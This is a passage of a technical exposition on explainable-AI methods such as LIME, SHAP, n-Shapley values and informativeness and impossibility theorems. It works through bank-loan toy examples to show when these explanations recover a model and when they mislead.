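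LIME's default weights can also give the largest coefficient to a feature that could not change the prediction on its own. Suppose a bank gives a score of 1 to people in the top quarter for both income and years in the job, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant with a top-quarter income who has just started her job scores 0. LIME gives her income a coefficient of 0.23 and her time in the job −0.11. Income ranks first, although changing her income alone could not raise her score. The coefficient is positive because some variations combine her income bin with a long time in the job, and LIME gives these distant variations considerable weight. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same pattern in models made of decision trees and consider it undesirable, though they note that it should fade as the number of features grows. The explanation correctly reflects that high earners score better on average,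 but it would mislead her as advice on what to change.

### Images and text

For images, LIME switches each patch on or off with equal probability. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that as the kernel width grows, a patch's coefficient approaches the average score with the patch on minus the average score with it off.

The coefficients depend on how a patch is turned "off". By default, the software replaces a patch with its own average colour. A patch of plain blue sky looks almost the same afterwards, so its coefficient will be close to zero even if the model relies heavily on the sky. A fixed replacement colour, such as black, can give a different result.

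The size of LIME's coefficients also depends on where the patch boundaries fall. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape falls across p patches, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), because a patch makes a difference only when all the others containing part of the shape are on. The coefficient is therefore about 1 if the shape lies within one patch, and about 0.125 for each patch if it falls across four. LIME highlights the right part of the picture in both cases. The formula matched runs on an image of a handwritten digit, with 1,000 variations each.

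For a model that is linear in the pixels, LIME's coefficient for a patch is the sum, over the patch's pixels, of the model's coefficient times the pixel's value. Integrated gradients summed over each patch give similar values, and in experiments this also held for sufficiently smooth models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) likewise derives the limiting coefficients for words and finds that they are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

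In all these versions, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show how much follows from this property. If an attribution method has it, and if small changes to a continuous model cause only small changes in the attributions, then each attribution is an integral

φⱼ = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ(y),

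where μⱼ assigns positive or negative weight to regions of the input space. Choosing an attribution method of this kind therefore amounts to choosing the weights. They start from models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, decide what attribution each box should get, and build up the attribution for any continuous model from there.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau don't derive LIME this way, but its limiting coefficients can be read in the same terms. With bins, the weights are positive on variations in the input's bin and negative on those outside it. For the cubic, they are positive to the right of the input and negative to the left, and the width s determines how far out they reach. The width and the bins thus determine which of the model's scores affect a coefficient, and whether a higher score raises or lowers it.

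### What a user can do about it

A user can avoid, or at least detect, some of the instabilities identified in the theory. Running LIME with four bins and then with five shows whether a coefficient depends on where the boundaries fall. A user can also turn the bins off. As Patel notes, a coefficient is then a local slope per standard deviation of the feature in the training data. This removes the jumps at the boundaries but makes the kernel width matter for curved models, as in the cubic example. Trying several widths then shows whether the coefficient keeps its sign over the range of changes the user cares about.

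No formula gives the right width, and Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper describes finding a well-founded rule as an open problem. Their second paper recommends large widths, which avoid the region where coefficients vanish or behave erratically, and considers the default satisfactory. Large widths make the explanation steadier by making it less local, which suits a user who wants to compare the applicant with borrowers in general, but not one who wants to know about small changes to one application. *Green LIME* (2025) tunes the width for each input by running LIME repeatedly, and acknowledges that this is inefficient when queries to the model are resource-intensive. Even a careful search can't determine which slope, −2.25 or 9, a user should care about.

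### What the formulas leave out

The formulas describe the coefficients LIME approaches as the number of variations grows, but the guarantees about how quickly it approaches them are weak. For ten features, four bins and scores between 0 and 1, the condition in the sequel's theorem requires more than 10¹⁶ variations, while the software uses 5,000 by default. The condition is sufficient but evidently far from necessary, because in experiments with ten and twenty features, coefficients averaged over 100 runs at the default setting closely matched the predictions. At small widths the limit is harder to reach, and the formulas are a less reliable guide to the result of a single run.

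Even when LIME's explanation has converged to its limit, it may still describe the model poorly. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with "anchored" linear explanations, which must satisfy a constraint that LIME's fit violates. On all four benchmarks, anchored explanations computed from 100 variations had a lower error than LIME explanations computed from 100,000, and adding variations hardly reduced LIME's error. The error measure comes from the paper's own framework, so the comparison doesn't show that LIME is worse for every purpose.

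The analysis does not cover some ordinary uses of LIME. The sequel assumes that all features are continuous, that the input lies within the range of the data and that LIME reports every coefficient, but many tables contain categories such as occupation, and users often ask for only the top few features. The exact results are for models with a convenient structure, such as sums, products and trees. The general formula holds for any bounded model, but for a large neural network it contains averages that nobody can calculate by hand.

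When features are correlated, the formula is exact, but LIME draws each feature separately, so many of the scores it averages come from off-data inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that two models have similar explanations if their scores differ little at every point within the range of the bins. That range includes off-data inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover two models that agree only on real borrowers.

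## What exactly does a SHAP value report?

A value function splits the model into main effects and interactions, and a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. Bordt and von Luxburg derive this description, which is equivalent to the Shapley formula but easier to interpret. The formula itself averages over every order of the features, which gives little idea of what the results mean.

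### Splitting a model into effects

The toy model is f = 3·x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂, where x₁ stands for a steady job and x₂ for a home. For the applicant with both, the value function was 2 when nothing was known, 4 when only the job was known, 2.5 when only the home was known, and 5 when both were known.

A feature's main effect is the change in the expected score when we learn that feature alone. The job's main effect is 4 − 2 = 2, and the home's is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Adding both to the average of 2 gives 4.5, but the prediction is 5. The missing 0.5 is the interaction between the job and the home.

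For a group S of any size, the effect is

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L),

where the sum runs over every subset L of S, including the empty set and S itself. The formula takes the value of knowing the whole group and removes everything that smaller groups already account for. Adding up the effects of all groups gives the prediction exactly. This works for any value function that equals the prediction when all features are known and that otherwise depends only on the known values. Interventional and observational SHAP both meet these conditions.

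Carrying out the calculation for all four possible applicants gives

f = 2 + 4·(x₁ − ½) + (x₂ − ½) + 2·(x₁ − ½)·(x₂ − ½).

Multiplying this out gives 3·x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂, so it is the same model written differently. The original formula splits the applicant's score into 3 for the job, 0 for the home and 2 for the pair. That split also has a value function, which sets every unknown feature to zero and gives SHAP values of 4 for the job and 1 for the home.

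Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, in general, the value functions that meet the two conditions correspond one-to-one with the ways of splitting the model. The dispute over value functions is therefore also about which part of a score belongs to one feature alone and which part to several features jointly.

### Why each feature gets an equal share

The value of knowing a set of features is the sum of the effects of all the groups inside that set. As we learn the features one at a time, an interaction enters the expected score only when we learn the last of its features, and in that order the last feature gets all the credit for it. Each of the k features in an interaction comes last in one k-th of the orders. Averaging over all orders therefore gives each of them one k-th of the interaction:

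φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/d) f₁₂…d,

where each sum runs over the groups of that size that contain feature i.

In the toy model, the job gets 2 + 0.5/2 = 2.25 and the home gets 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75, as before. Game theorists already knew this formula, and Bordt and von Luxburg cite a 1997 paper by Michel Grabisch for it. Their contribution is to connect it to the function the model computes.

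### When SHAP values recover the model

If a model has no interactions, SHAP has no joint effects to divide among the features. Such a model is a generalized additive model (GAM), a sum of functions of single features. Statisticians like GAMs because they can plot each function as a curve. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP recovers these curves exactly. A feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height over the reference dataset. This holds for curves of any shape, even when the features are correlated.

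For observational SHAP, the theorem also requires the features to be independent. To show that this condition is necessary, Bordt and von Luxburg use the model f = x₁ + x₂, where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The observational SHAP value of x₁ is

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)·x₁ − (ρ/2)·x₂,

and φ₂ is the same with the features swapped. If ρ is 0.8, the input (1, 0) gets the values 1.4 and −0.4. The second feature is exactly average and contributes nothing to the sum, but it gets a negative value because people with a high x₁ usually have a high x₂ as well. Interventional SHAP gives 1 and 0.

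The theorem applies to exact SHAP values, but users usually have estimates. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore trained a GAM on a travel dataset from US census surveys and explained it with the standard KernelSHAP software. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

Users can look for interactions by plotting one feature's interventional SHAP values for many people. If people with the same income have clearly different SHAP values for income, and sampling noise is too small to explain the difference, then income's effect on the model's output depends on at least one other feature. In the toy model, the job's SHAP value is 2.25 for an applicant who owns a home and 1.75 for one who doesn't.

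### Reporting the interactions separately

Bordt and von Luxburg also propose n-Shapley values, which show some of the interactions by giving a number to every group of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary SHAP values, and with n = 2 they match an earlier extension of SHAP to pairs. When n equals the number of features, they are the complete set of effects. For the toy model, n = 2 is enough, and the explanation is 2 for the job, 0.5 for the home and 0.5 for the pair.

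When n is smaller than the number of features in the largest interaction, the method redistributes the effects it can't represent, using weights that keep the total equal to the difference between the prediction and the average. The results can be surprising, for example when three features have no effects individually or in pairs but a joint effect of 6.

| n | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
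|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | not shown | not shown |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | not shown |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 6 over the three features and three pairs. With n = 2, every feature gets −1 although none has an effect of its own. A user who stops at pairs can read the numbers as the model's real effects only if the model has no interactions among three or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg extend the recovery theorem to show that n-Shapley values recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features. For observational SHAP, this again requires the independence condition.

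A full explanation quickly becomes too long to read, because ten features form 1,023 groups and twenty form more than a million. The charts that Bordt and von Luxburg propose show how much of each SHAP value comes from interactions of each size, but not always which features interact.

Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions in up to ten dimensions, which output 0 on white squares and 1 on black ones. On an ordinary board, knowing only a square's row doesn't help predict its colour. In k dimensions, predicting the colour likewise requires all k coordinates, so apart from the average, the function consists of a single interaction of k features. They estimated the value function using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples and repeated this with five random datasets.

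With enough samples, they could estimate an interaction of three features precisely. They could reliably detect an interaction of seven features, but measuring its size precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. This is partly because the formula for the effect combines eight estimated averages for three features and 128 for seven, each with its own error. With too few samples, these errors produced smaller interactions that the function doesn't contain.

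The same thing happened when Bordt and von Luxburg explained a real model on the travel data. The model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies a case by looking up the most similar past cases. With 500 samples for each average, the chart showed interactions among four and five features, but these partly vanished with 5,000 samples. Using all 133,549 training records changed the chart very little more. The main effects were already precise with 500 samples.

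In these experiments, nearest-neighbour classifiers tended to be less accurate than GAMs and relied heavily on large interactions, which made them hard to describe as a sum of effects. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that such a classifier is still easy to explain by showing the similar past cases that decided the outcome.

### What one explanation leaves out

Because ordinary SHAP values merge interactions into single numbers, different models can have the same explanation. Consider a second bank that scores applicants with

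g = 2 + 4.5·(x₁ − 0.5) + 1.5·(x₂ − 0.5).

This model has no interactions. For the applicant with a job and a home, both this model and f predict 5, with SHAP values of 2.25 and 0.75. The average score is 2 under both models.

| Applicant | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Job and home | 5 | 5 |
| Job only | 3 | 3.5 |
| Home only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

If the applicant sold her home, she would lose 2 points at the first bank and 1.5 at the second. She can't tell from her explanation which loss applies, and its figure of 0.75 for the home matches neither. An auditor with explanations for several applicants could tell the banks apart, because at the first bank, but not the second, the job's SHAP value varies among applicants who have jobs.

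A feature can also have a SHAP value of zero when it matters a great deal. Let f = x₁ − 2·x₁·x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the two are independent. The average prediction is 0, and the prediction at (1, 1) is −1. Knowing x₁ raises the expected score to 1, while knowing x₂ leaves it at 0. The main effects are therefore 1 and 0, and the interaction is −2. Half of the interaction cancels the main effect of x₁, which gives

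φ₁ = 1 − 1 = 0 and φ₂ = 0 − 1 = −1.

Yet switching x₁ from 1 to −1 changes the prediction from −1 to 1. A chart of the SHAP values would show no bar for x₁, just as it would for a feature the model ignores.

### Why SHAP doesn't describe the model near the input

Bordt and von Luxburg argue that SHAP values depend on the coordinates of the input but not on how the model behaves near that input. They therefore reject the description, often given of both SHAP and LIME, of a method that approximates a model around one input.

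Their point is easiest to see in an additive model, such as the bank's rule of one point per £1,000 of income up to £30,000. If past borrowers get 24 points on average, an applicant on £29,900 has a SHAP value of 5.9, and one on £30,100 has a value of 6. The gradient drops to zero between these two applicants, but the SHAP values don't show this. They measure how many points each applicant got compared with the average, not how a small rise in income would change the score.

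Han and colleagues, by contrast, included KernelSHAP among the methods that approximate f locally. KernelSHAP does fit a linear function, but to the value of knowing different sets of features. With ten features, a set with one known feature gets the same weight as a set with nine. When only one feature is known, the other nine values come from borrowers in the reference dataset, who may be nothing like the applicant. The explanation is local in that it concerns one prediction, but many of the inputs used to compute it can be far from the applicant's.

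### The objection that SHAP treats every model as a sum

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) traces several difficulties to additivity, one of the assumptions behind Shapley's formula. Additivity requires the values for a sum of two games to equal the sums of the values for each game. This is natural for models that are themselves sums, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it makes the results uninformative for other models.

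Their main example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and have an average of zero. Every feature then gets the same SHAP value, the prediction divided by the number of features. If there are two features with values 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. This is because the model has no main effects, only one interaction of all its features, which the equal-sharing formula divides equally among them.

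Whether this is a fault depends on what we compare the prediction with. If we average over either feature instead of using its value, the expected score drops from 1 to 0, so the two features deserve equal credit for the gap. But raising the second feature by 1 would add 10 to the score, while raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1, so two equal SHAP values would not help someone decide which feature to change.

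Kumar and colleagues also object that observational SHAP values can change when the same information is recorded as two features instead of one. Suppose the bank records home ownership in two columns that always agree. The model's scores for real applicants stay the same, but the job's value in the toy example rises from 2.25 to 2.33. Each home column gets 0.33, so the home's total falls from 0.75 to 0.67. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different numbers in this way.

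Kumar and colleagues also consider what SHAP values could mean to a person who wants an explanation. One reading is that they explain why the model made this prediction rather than the average one. The average may be an odd comparison, since there may be no applicant who receives it. In the toy example the average score is 2, but every borrower scores 0, 3 or 5.

SHAP values are also a poor guide to action. If a model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a person with x = 1 has a prediction of 2 and a SHAP value of 2. She might take the large positive value as a reason to increase x, but any change to x would lower her prediction.

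An example about beetles is weaker evidence against SHAP than Kumar and colleagues suggest. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. This beetle lives at that temperature and has both mutations. People asked to explain its wings tend to name the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing the credit among the three causes. But if the beetle is compared with one that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The necessary cause gets much more credit than the others, although the values alone don't show that it was necessary.

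The paper concludes that Shapley values don't suit the problem of feature importance in general, and that people should use them only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem identifies one such setting, additive models, but they don't claim that Shapley values are an appropriate explanation for every function.

### The objection that SHAP misses relevant features

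Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-authors judge SHAP against a logical definition of importance. A set of features guarantees the prediction if holding those features at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

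*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can have a SHAP value of zero, irrelevant features can have nonzero values, and an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, some functions produce such reversals.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example, restated here in terms of the bank. Everyone with a steady job scores 1. People without a job score 1.5 if they own a home and −0.5 if they don't. All four combinations are equally common, and the applicant has both a job and a home. Her job guarantees her score of 1, so the job is relevant and the home is irrelevant. Yet the SHAP value is 0 for the job and 0.25 for the home.

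The average score is 0.75. Learning that she has a job raises the expected score by 0.25, and learning that she owns a home raises it by 0.5. Adding both increases to the average would give 1.5, but she scores 1, so the interaction is −0.5. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, which leaves 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the job and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the home. The job's effect cancels out as in the earlier example with x₁ − 2·x₁·x₂. Because the features are independent, interventional and observational SHAP give the same values here.

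To answer the objection that such step-like models are artificial, Létoffé and colleagues also construct examples with continuous features and smoothly changing scores. In these examples, the relevant feature again gets a SHAP value of zero.

These examples refute a common reading of SHAP charts. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) quotes a statement from the early literature that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "no influence" means that the feature never affects any applicant's score, but not if it means only that the feature can't affect this applicant's score. The home in the example can't change her score and still gets 0.25. A value of 0 also doesn't imply that a feature has no influence.

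The examples do not clearly show a fault in SHAP itself. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading unless the features that score zero are exactly the irrelevant ones. Under that definition, the proofs show that SHAP and relevance are different measures, and whether SHAP misleads someone depends on which one they wanted. The SHAP values correctly explain why the applicant scored 0.25 above average, but someone who wants to know what secured her score needs the relevance measure.

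### Replacing the value function

The critics themselves have moved in this direction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanations "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) attributed the problem only to the value function and kept Shapley's formula. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva) likewise modifies SHAP scores, whereas earlier proposals had abandoned Shapley values.

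Their new value function is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature then always gets a score of zero. The table compares these "corrected" scores with ordinary SHAP values for the applicant with a job and a home, listing the job first. In the last row, the toy model's bank lends to anyone who scores at least 3, and both methods explain that decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal).

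| What is explained | SHAP | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 in the critics' example | 0 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |
| Score of 5 in the toy model | 2.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Loan granted in the toy model | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

In the second row, the corrected scores are equal because it takes both features to guarantee a score of exactly 5. They don't reflect that losing the job would lower the applicant's score by 5 points and losing the home by only 2. Létoffé and colleagues require the corrected scores to stay the same when someone replaces the model's outputs with other values, as long as no other output becomes equal to the one being explained, so the sizes of the differences between outputs can't matter. That suits a model that sorts cases into categories, but it discards information that an applicant may want about a numerical score. In the third row, the two methods agree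 that only the job mattered for the decision.

Another drawback of relevance is that a guarantee must hold for every possible input, so home ownership can become relevant just because it would change the outcome for one combination of features that no applicant has. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid some of this problem, and much of the computation, by checking the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. They acknowledge that the results may then differ from those for the model itself.

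Their software, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores in this way. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits. To keep the comparison fair, nuSHAP used the same artificial inputs SHAP had generated. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 for an iris dataset with four features, 0.37 for census incomes and 0.00 for the digits.

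The low agreement in Marques-Silva and colleagues' experiments shows that the conflict also occurs outside invented examples, and that users can't treat SHAP's top features as a list of the relevant ones. The researchers consider these results conclusive evidence of SHAP's flaws, but the experiments use nuSHAP's ranking as the standard, so they can't show which ranking is more useful to users.

### When a SHAP value will mislead

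*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) argues that people should avoid SHAP scores because it is unclear when they mislead. The equal-sharing formula removes part of this uncertainty, at least for interventional SHAP. A feature that the model uses can get a score of zero because its main effect and its shares of interactions cancel, as in the examples above, or because its value is average. The second can happen in a model without interactions, as it did with income in the bank's linear score.

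The opposite conflict, in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero SHAP value, can't occur for the exact score of an additive model if the features can take any combination of values. If the feature's curve varies at all, changing the feature's value can change the score, so the feature is relevant. If the curve is flat, the feature's interventional SHAP value is zero. Irrelevant features can therefore get credit only when the model contains interactions. This fits *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which describes misleading assignments "under certain model structures".

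To find out whether a particular SHAP value of zero results from large effects canceling out, a user has to estimate the interactions, and the checkerboard test shows how difficult that becomes beyond a few features. It is often easier to test directly whether the feature matters. Anyone who can query the model can change that feature, keep the rest of the application the same and see whether the score changes.

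Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. This is reasonable where a publication treated a small SHAP value as proof that a feature could be ignored, or a large one as proof that changing the feature would change the outcome. The counterexamples don't affect the conclusions of publications that used SHAP values only to describe how predictions differ from the average, because those conclusions don't depend on either inference.

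## When does an explanation reveal anything about a complex model?

LIME's coefficients and SHAP values are easiest to interpret when the model is linear or additive, but people mostly need explanations of more complex models, such as deep networks and large forests. Günther and colleagues conjecture that any model with useful explanations at every input must already be simple. They and others have proved theorems that support parts of this conjecture, each using a different definition of "useful".

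### Measuring information

Suppose a refused applicant knows her score and that the bank's model belongs to some set of functions, such as all linear functions or all decision trees. Her score rules out the functions in the set that would have scored her differently. The bank's explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the functions that remain form a less complex set than before.

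They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs from the data and toss a coin for each, so that its label σ is +1 or −1. Then choose the function in the set that matches these labels best. The average quality of the best match is the set's Rademacher complexity:

R = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ].

If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the set always contains a function that matches the labels perfectly, R is 1. If the set contains only one function, R is 0, because a fixed function agrees with coin tosses only by chance.

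An explanation can rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. The gradient of a decision tree is zero at almost every input, so learning that it is zero rules out only the trees with a step exactly at the applicant's position. The remaining trees fit random labels just as well as before. An explanation that only repeats the score is also uninformative, although it is perfectly faithful to the model. For linear functions, by contrast, the score and the gradient together determine the whole function, so R drops to 0.

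### A nearly straight line with wild slopes

Consider the model

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(10000x).

Suppose a model's score is x + 0.01·sin(10000x). The score is never more than 0.01 away from x, so its graph would look like a straight line. But its slope is 1 + 100·cos(10000x), which falls from a maximum of 101 at x = 0 to a minimum of −99 at about x = 0.000314. Someone who relied on the slope at x = 0 would expect the score to rise by 101 between x = 0 and x = 1, when it actually rises by about 1.

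Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative over the set of all differentiable functions that stay this close to a linear one. The same is true of all differentiable functions with scores between −1 and 1, and of all polynomials if their degree has no limit. This is because we can start with a function that fits the random labels well and bend it near the applicant until its slope at her position matches the explanation. If the bent region is small enough to contain none of the n inputs, the function's scores on those inputs stay the same, so it fits the labels as well as before.

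Bending a function within a tiny region requires sharp curvature, so the gradient becomes informative if its size is limited and it can change by at most β per unit of distance. Limiting its size alone isn't enough. Given β, the model's score at distance r from the applicant differs from the straight-line prediction by at most βr²/2. In the example, β is a million, so even at a distance of 0.0001 the bound still allows an error of 0.005. The gradient counts as informative once the applicant knows β, but it is nearly worthless to her. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation contains.

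The bank could also add to the explanation a guarantee of how quickly the gradient can change within a stated distance of the applicant. Such an explanation is informative for all differentiable functions whose gradients have a known maximum size. In the example, an honest bank would have to disclose that the gradient can change by a million per unit of distance, which would at least warn the applicant.

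Smoothing works very well on this model. SmoothGrad and LIME without bins both return the average slope over a neighbourhood. With a width s of 0.001, the oscillations shrink by a factor of e⁵⁰, and the result is 1 to many decimal places. But the user must know that the oscillations are narrower than the neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues also expect their negative results to extend to gradients smoothed over small regions.

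### SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals

The oscillations hardly affect SHAP, which compares the score with an average over the whole population, so Günther and colleagues use a different argument for interventional SHAP. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with her. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn borrower almost certainly shares none. SHAP is therefore uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can use tiny leaves to give n random borrowers any labels and still produce the SHAP values reported for the applicant.

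The result also holds for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers the heights of those curves. An applicant who earns £41,237.18 learns how far the income curve is above or below its average at that exact income, but if the curve can jump anywhere, its height at £41,238 could be anything.

SHAP becomes informative when the trees have a known maximum depth and n is large enough. Subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the applicant's score gives the model's average score. If a shallow tree must use all its leaves to fit the random labels, that average can't be arbitrary.

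The toy model with two features, job and home, shows what even an informative explanation leaves undetermined. The applicant knows that she scores 5, that her SHAP values are 2.25 for the job and 0.75 for the home, and that the four combinations of features are equally common. Her SHAP values add up to 3, so the average score is 5 − 3 = 2, and the scores of the other three combinations must add up to 3. The difference between her SHAP values implies that someone with only a job scores 3 points more than someone with only a home. If "home only" scores q, then "job only" scores q + 3 and "neither" scores −2q. The explanation has reduced three unknown scores to one, and the two banks that earlier gave identical explanations have q = 0 and q = 0.5. With twenty yes-or-no features, however, the explanation would supply only 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknown scores.

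Anchors and counterfactuals follow a similar pattern.

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Additional knowledge that makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | limits on steepness and curvature |
| Interventional SHAP | trees of unlimited depth | a maximum depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | trees of unlimited depth | a maximum depth, or that there are no exceptions |
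| Counterfactual | all differentiable functions, trees of unlimited depth | a maximum depth, a limit on steepness, or that no closer counterfactual exists |

Suppose an applicant earning £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She still doesn't know whether she would have got it with £45,001. But if the bank adds that her score at £45,000 would be 2 points above the threshold, and that the score changes by at most 1 point per £1,000, she can conclude that any income from £43,000 to £47,000 would get her the loan. If she learns instead that £45,000 is the nearest income that reverses the decision, she knows that a smaller rise would not help. Günther and colleagues point out that practical software uses a local search to find a nearby counterfactual, which is not guaranteed to be the nearest.

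### Information that the measure misses

Günther and colleagues conclude from these results that recipients can deduce nothing tangible from current explanations unless they know that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. This conclusion goes further than the theorems. An anchor with 95 percent precision is uninformative over trees of unlimited depth, but it implies that 95 percent of the people who meet its conditions get the same decision, however deep the tree is. The applicant who could have had a loan with an income of £45,000 has also learned something definite, but only about that income.

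Rademacher complexity does not capture such facts because it depends on the best-fitting function in the set. Suppose an auditor's set of possible models contains all differentiable functions with scores between −1 and 1, and she then learns for certain that the model ignores age. The remaining set is just as complex, because functions of income alone can fit any labels on n people with different incomes. By this definition she has gained no information, even though she may have learned what she wanted to know.

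Günther and colleagues' definition doesn't specify what the recipient wants to learn, which they regard as an advantage because it makes their negative results more general. The results apply to every way of using the explanation to limit the model's possible behaviour on a few new inputs, but not to averages and proportions. Günther and colleagues also argue that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them will be uninformative together. But an auditor who sees the scores of 1,000 randomly drawn borrowers can estimate the model's average score to within about 0.06, even though the functions that match all 1,000 scores can still fit new random labels perfectly.

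The theorems also depend on what the recipient knows about the model rather than how complex it is. If a bank uses a linear formula but doesn't say so, the gradient is uninformative to an applicant who can assume only that the formula is differentiable. Once the bank reveals that the formula is linear, she can work out the whole formula from the same gradient and her score.

### How complex are trained models?

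Real decision trees have limited depth. A tree trained on 1,000 records normally has at most 1,000 leaves, because each leaf contains at least one record. If the applicant knows the limit, the positive theorem applies to her, and SHAP is informative for some large n. The theorem doesn't show whether she learns much, and a tree with 1,000 leaves can behave quite differently for two similar people.

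Günther and colleagues cite research on neural networks that classify images. The gradients of ordinary networks are often noisy and hard to interpret, while those of networks trained to resist small changes in the input frequently make sense to people. Other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. Ordinary networks may therefore be too irregular for plain gradients to reveal much, but accuracy does not require such irregularity. Nobody has established which values of β would make gradients useful in practice, so a bank can't use the theorems to tell whether its network is smooth enough.

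*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* measures complexity by the length of computer programs. It considers explanations that let someone reproduce a model's outputs on a finite list of inputs and check that they are right. Such an explanation must include everything needed to apply it, such as a rule for deciding which local explanation covers which input, and a list of exceptions. The complete package can be turned into a program that simulates the model on those inputs, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. A short local explanation therefore compresses the model's behavior only if the parts left out are simple as well. This supports the conjecture for exact explanations, but someone content with a rule that is right 95 percent of the time doesn't need the list of exceptions.

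### Does the score rise or fall nearby?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) starts from questions that users ask, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, rather than from a general measure of information. It considers attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's number depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but observational SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated.

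Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and half the people in the reference dataset earn £20,000 and half £60,000. The scores follow straight lines between the incomes listed here.

| Income | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 20 | 20 |
| £35,000 | 35 | 45 |
| £40,000 | 40 | 40 |
| £45,000 | 45 | 35 |
| £60,000 | 40 | 40 |

An applicant who earns £40,000 scores 40 at both banks, and the average score in the reference dataset is 30, so her SHAP value for income is 10 at both. But a small rise in income would raise her score at the first bank and lower it at the second. Any rule that uses only this SHAP value to predict the effect of a rise in income must make the same prediction for both banks, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

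Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any input, any attribution and any two ways the model might behave nearby. Completeness fixes only the difference between the score and the average, and changing the model's scores far from the applicant can adjust the average. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since the model may depend on just one of them. The theorem shows that, for any rule for telling rising models from falling ones, the probability of being right about the rising model it handles worst and the probability of being right about the falling model it handles worst add up to at most 1. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

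The theorem has two main assumptions. The reference dataset must include values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, which it almost always does. The set of possible models must also include functions that behave in the specified way inside that neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough neural networks of a common type can represent all such functions, but linear models cannot. If the applicant knows that a bank's formula is linear, she can find the exact slope for income by dividing her SHAP value for income by the difference between her income and the average, provided that the difference isn't zero.

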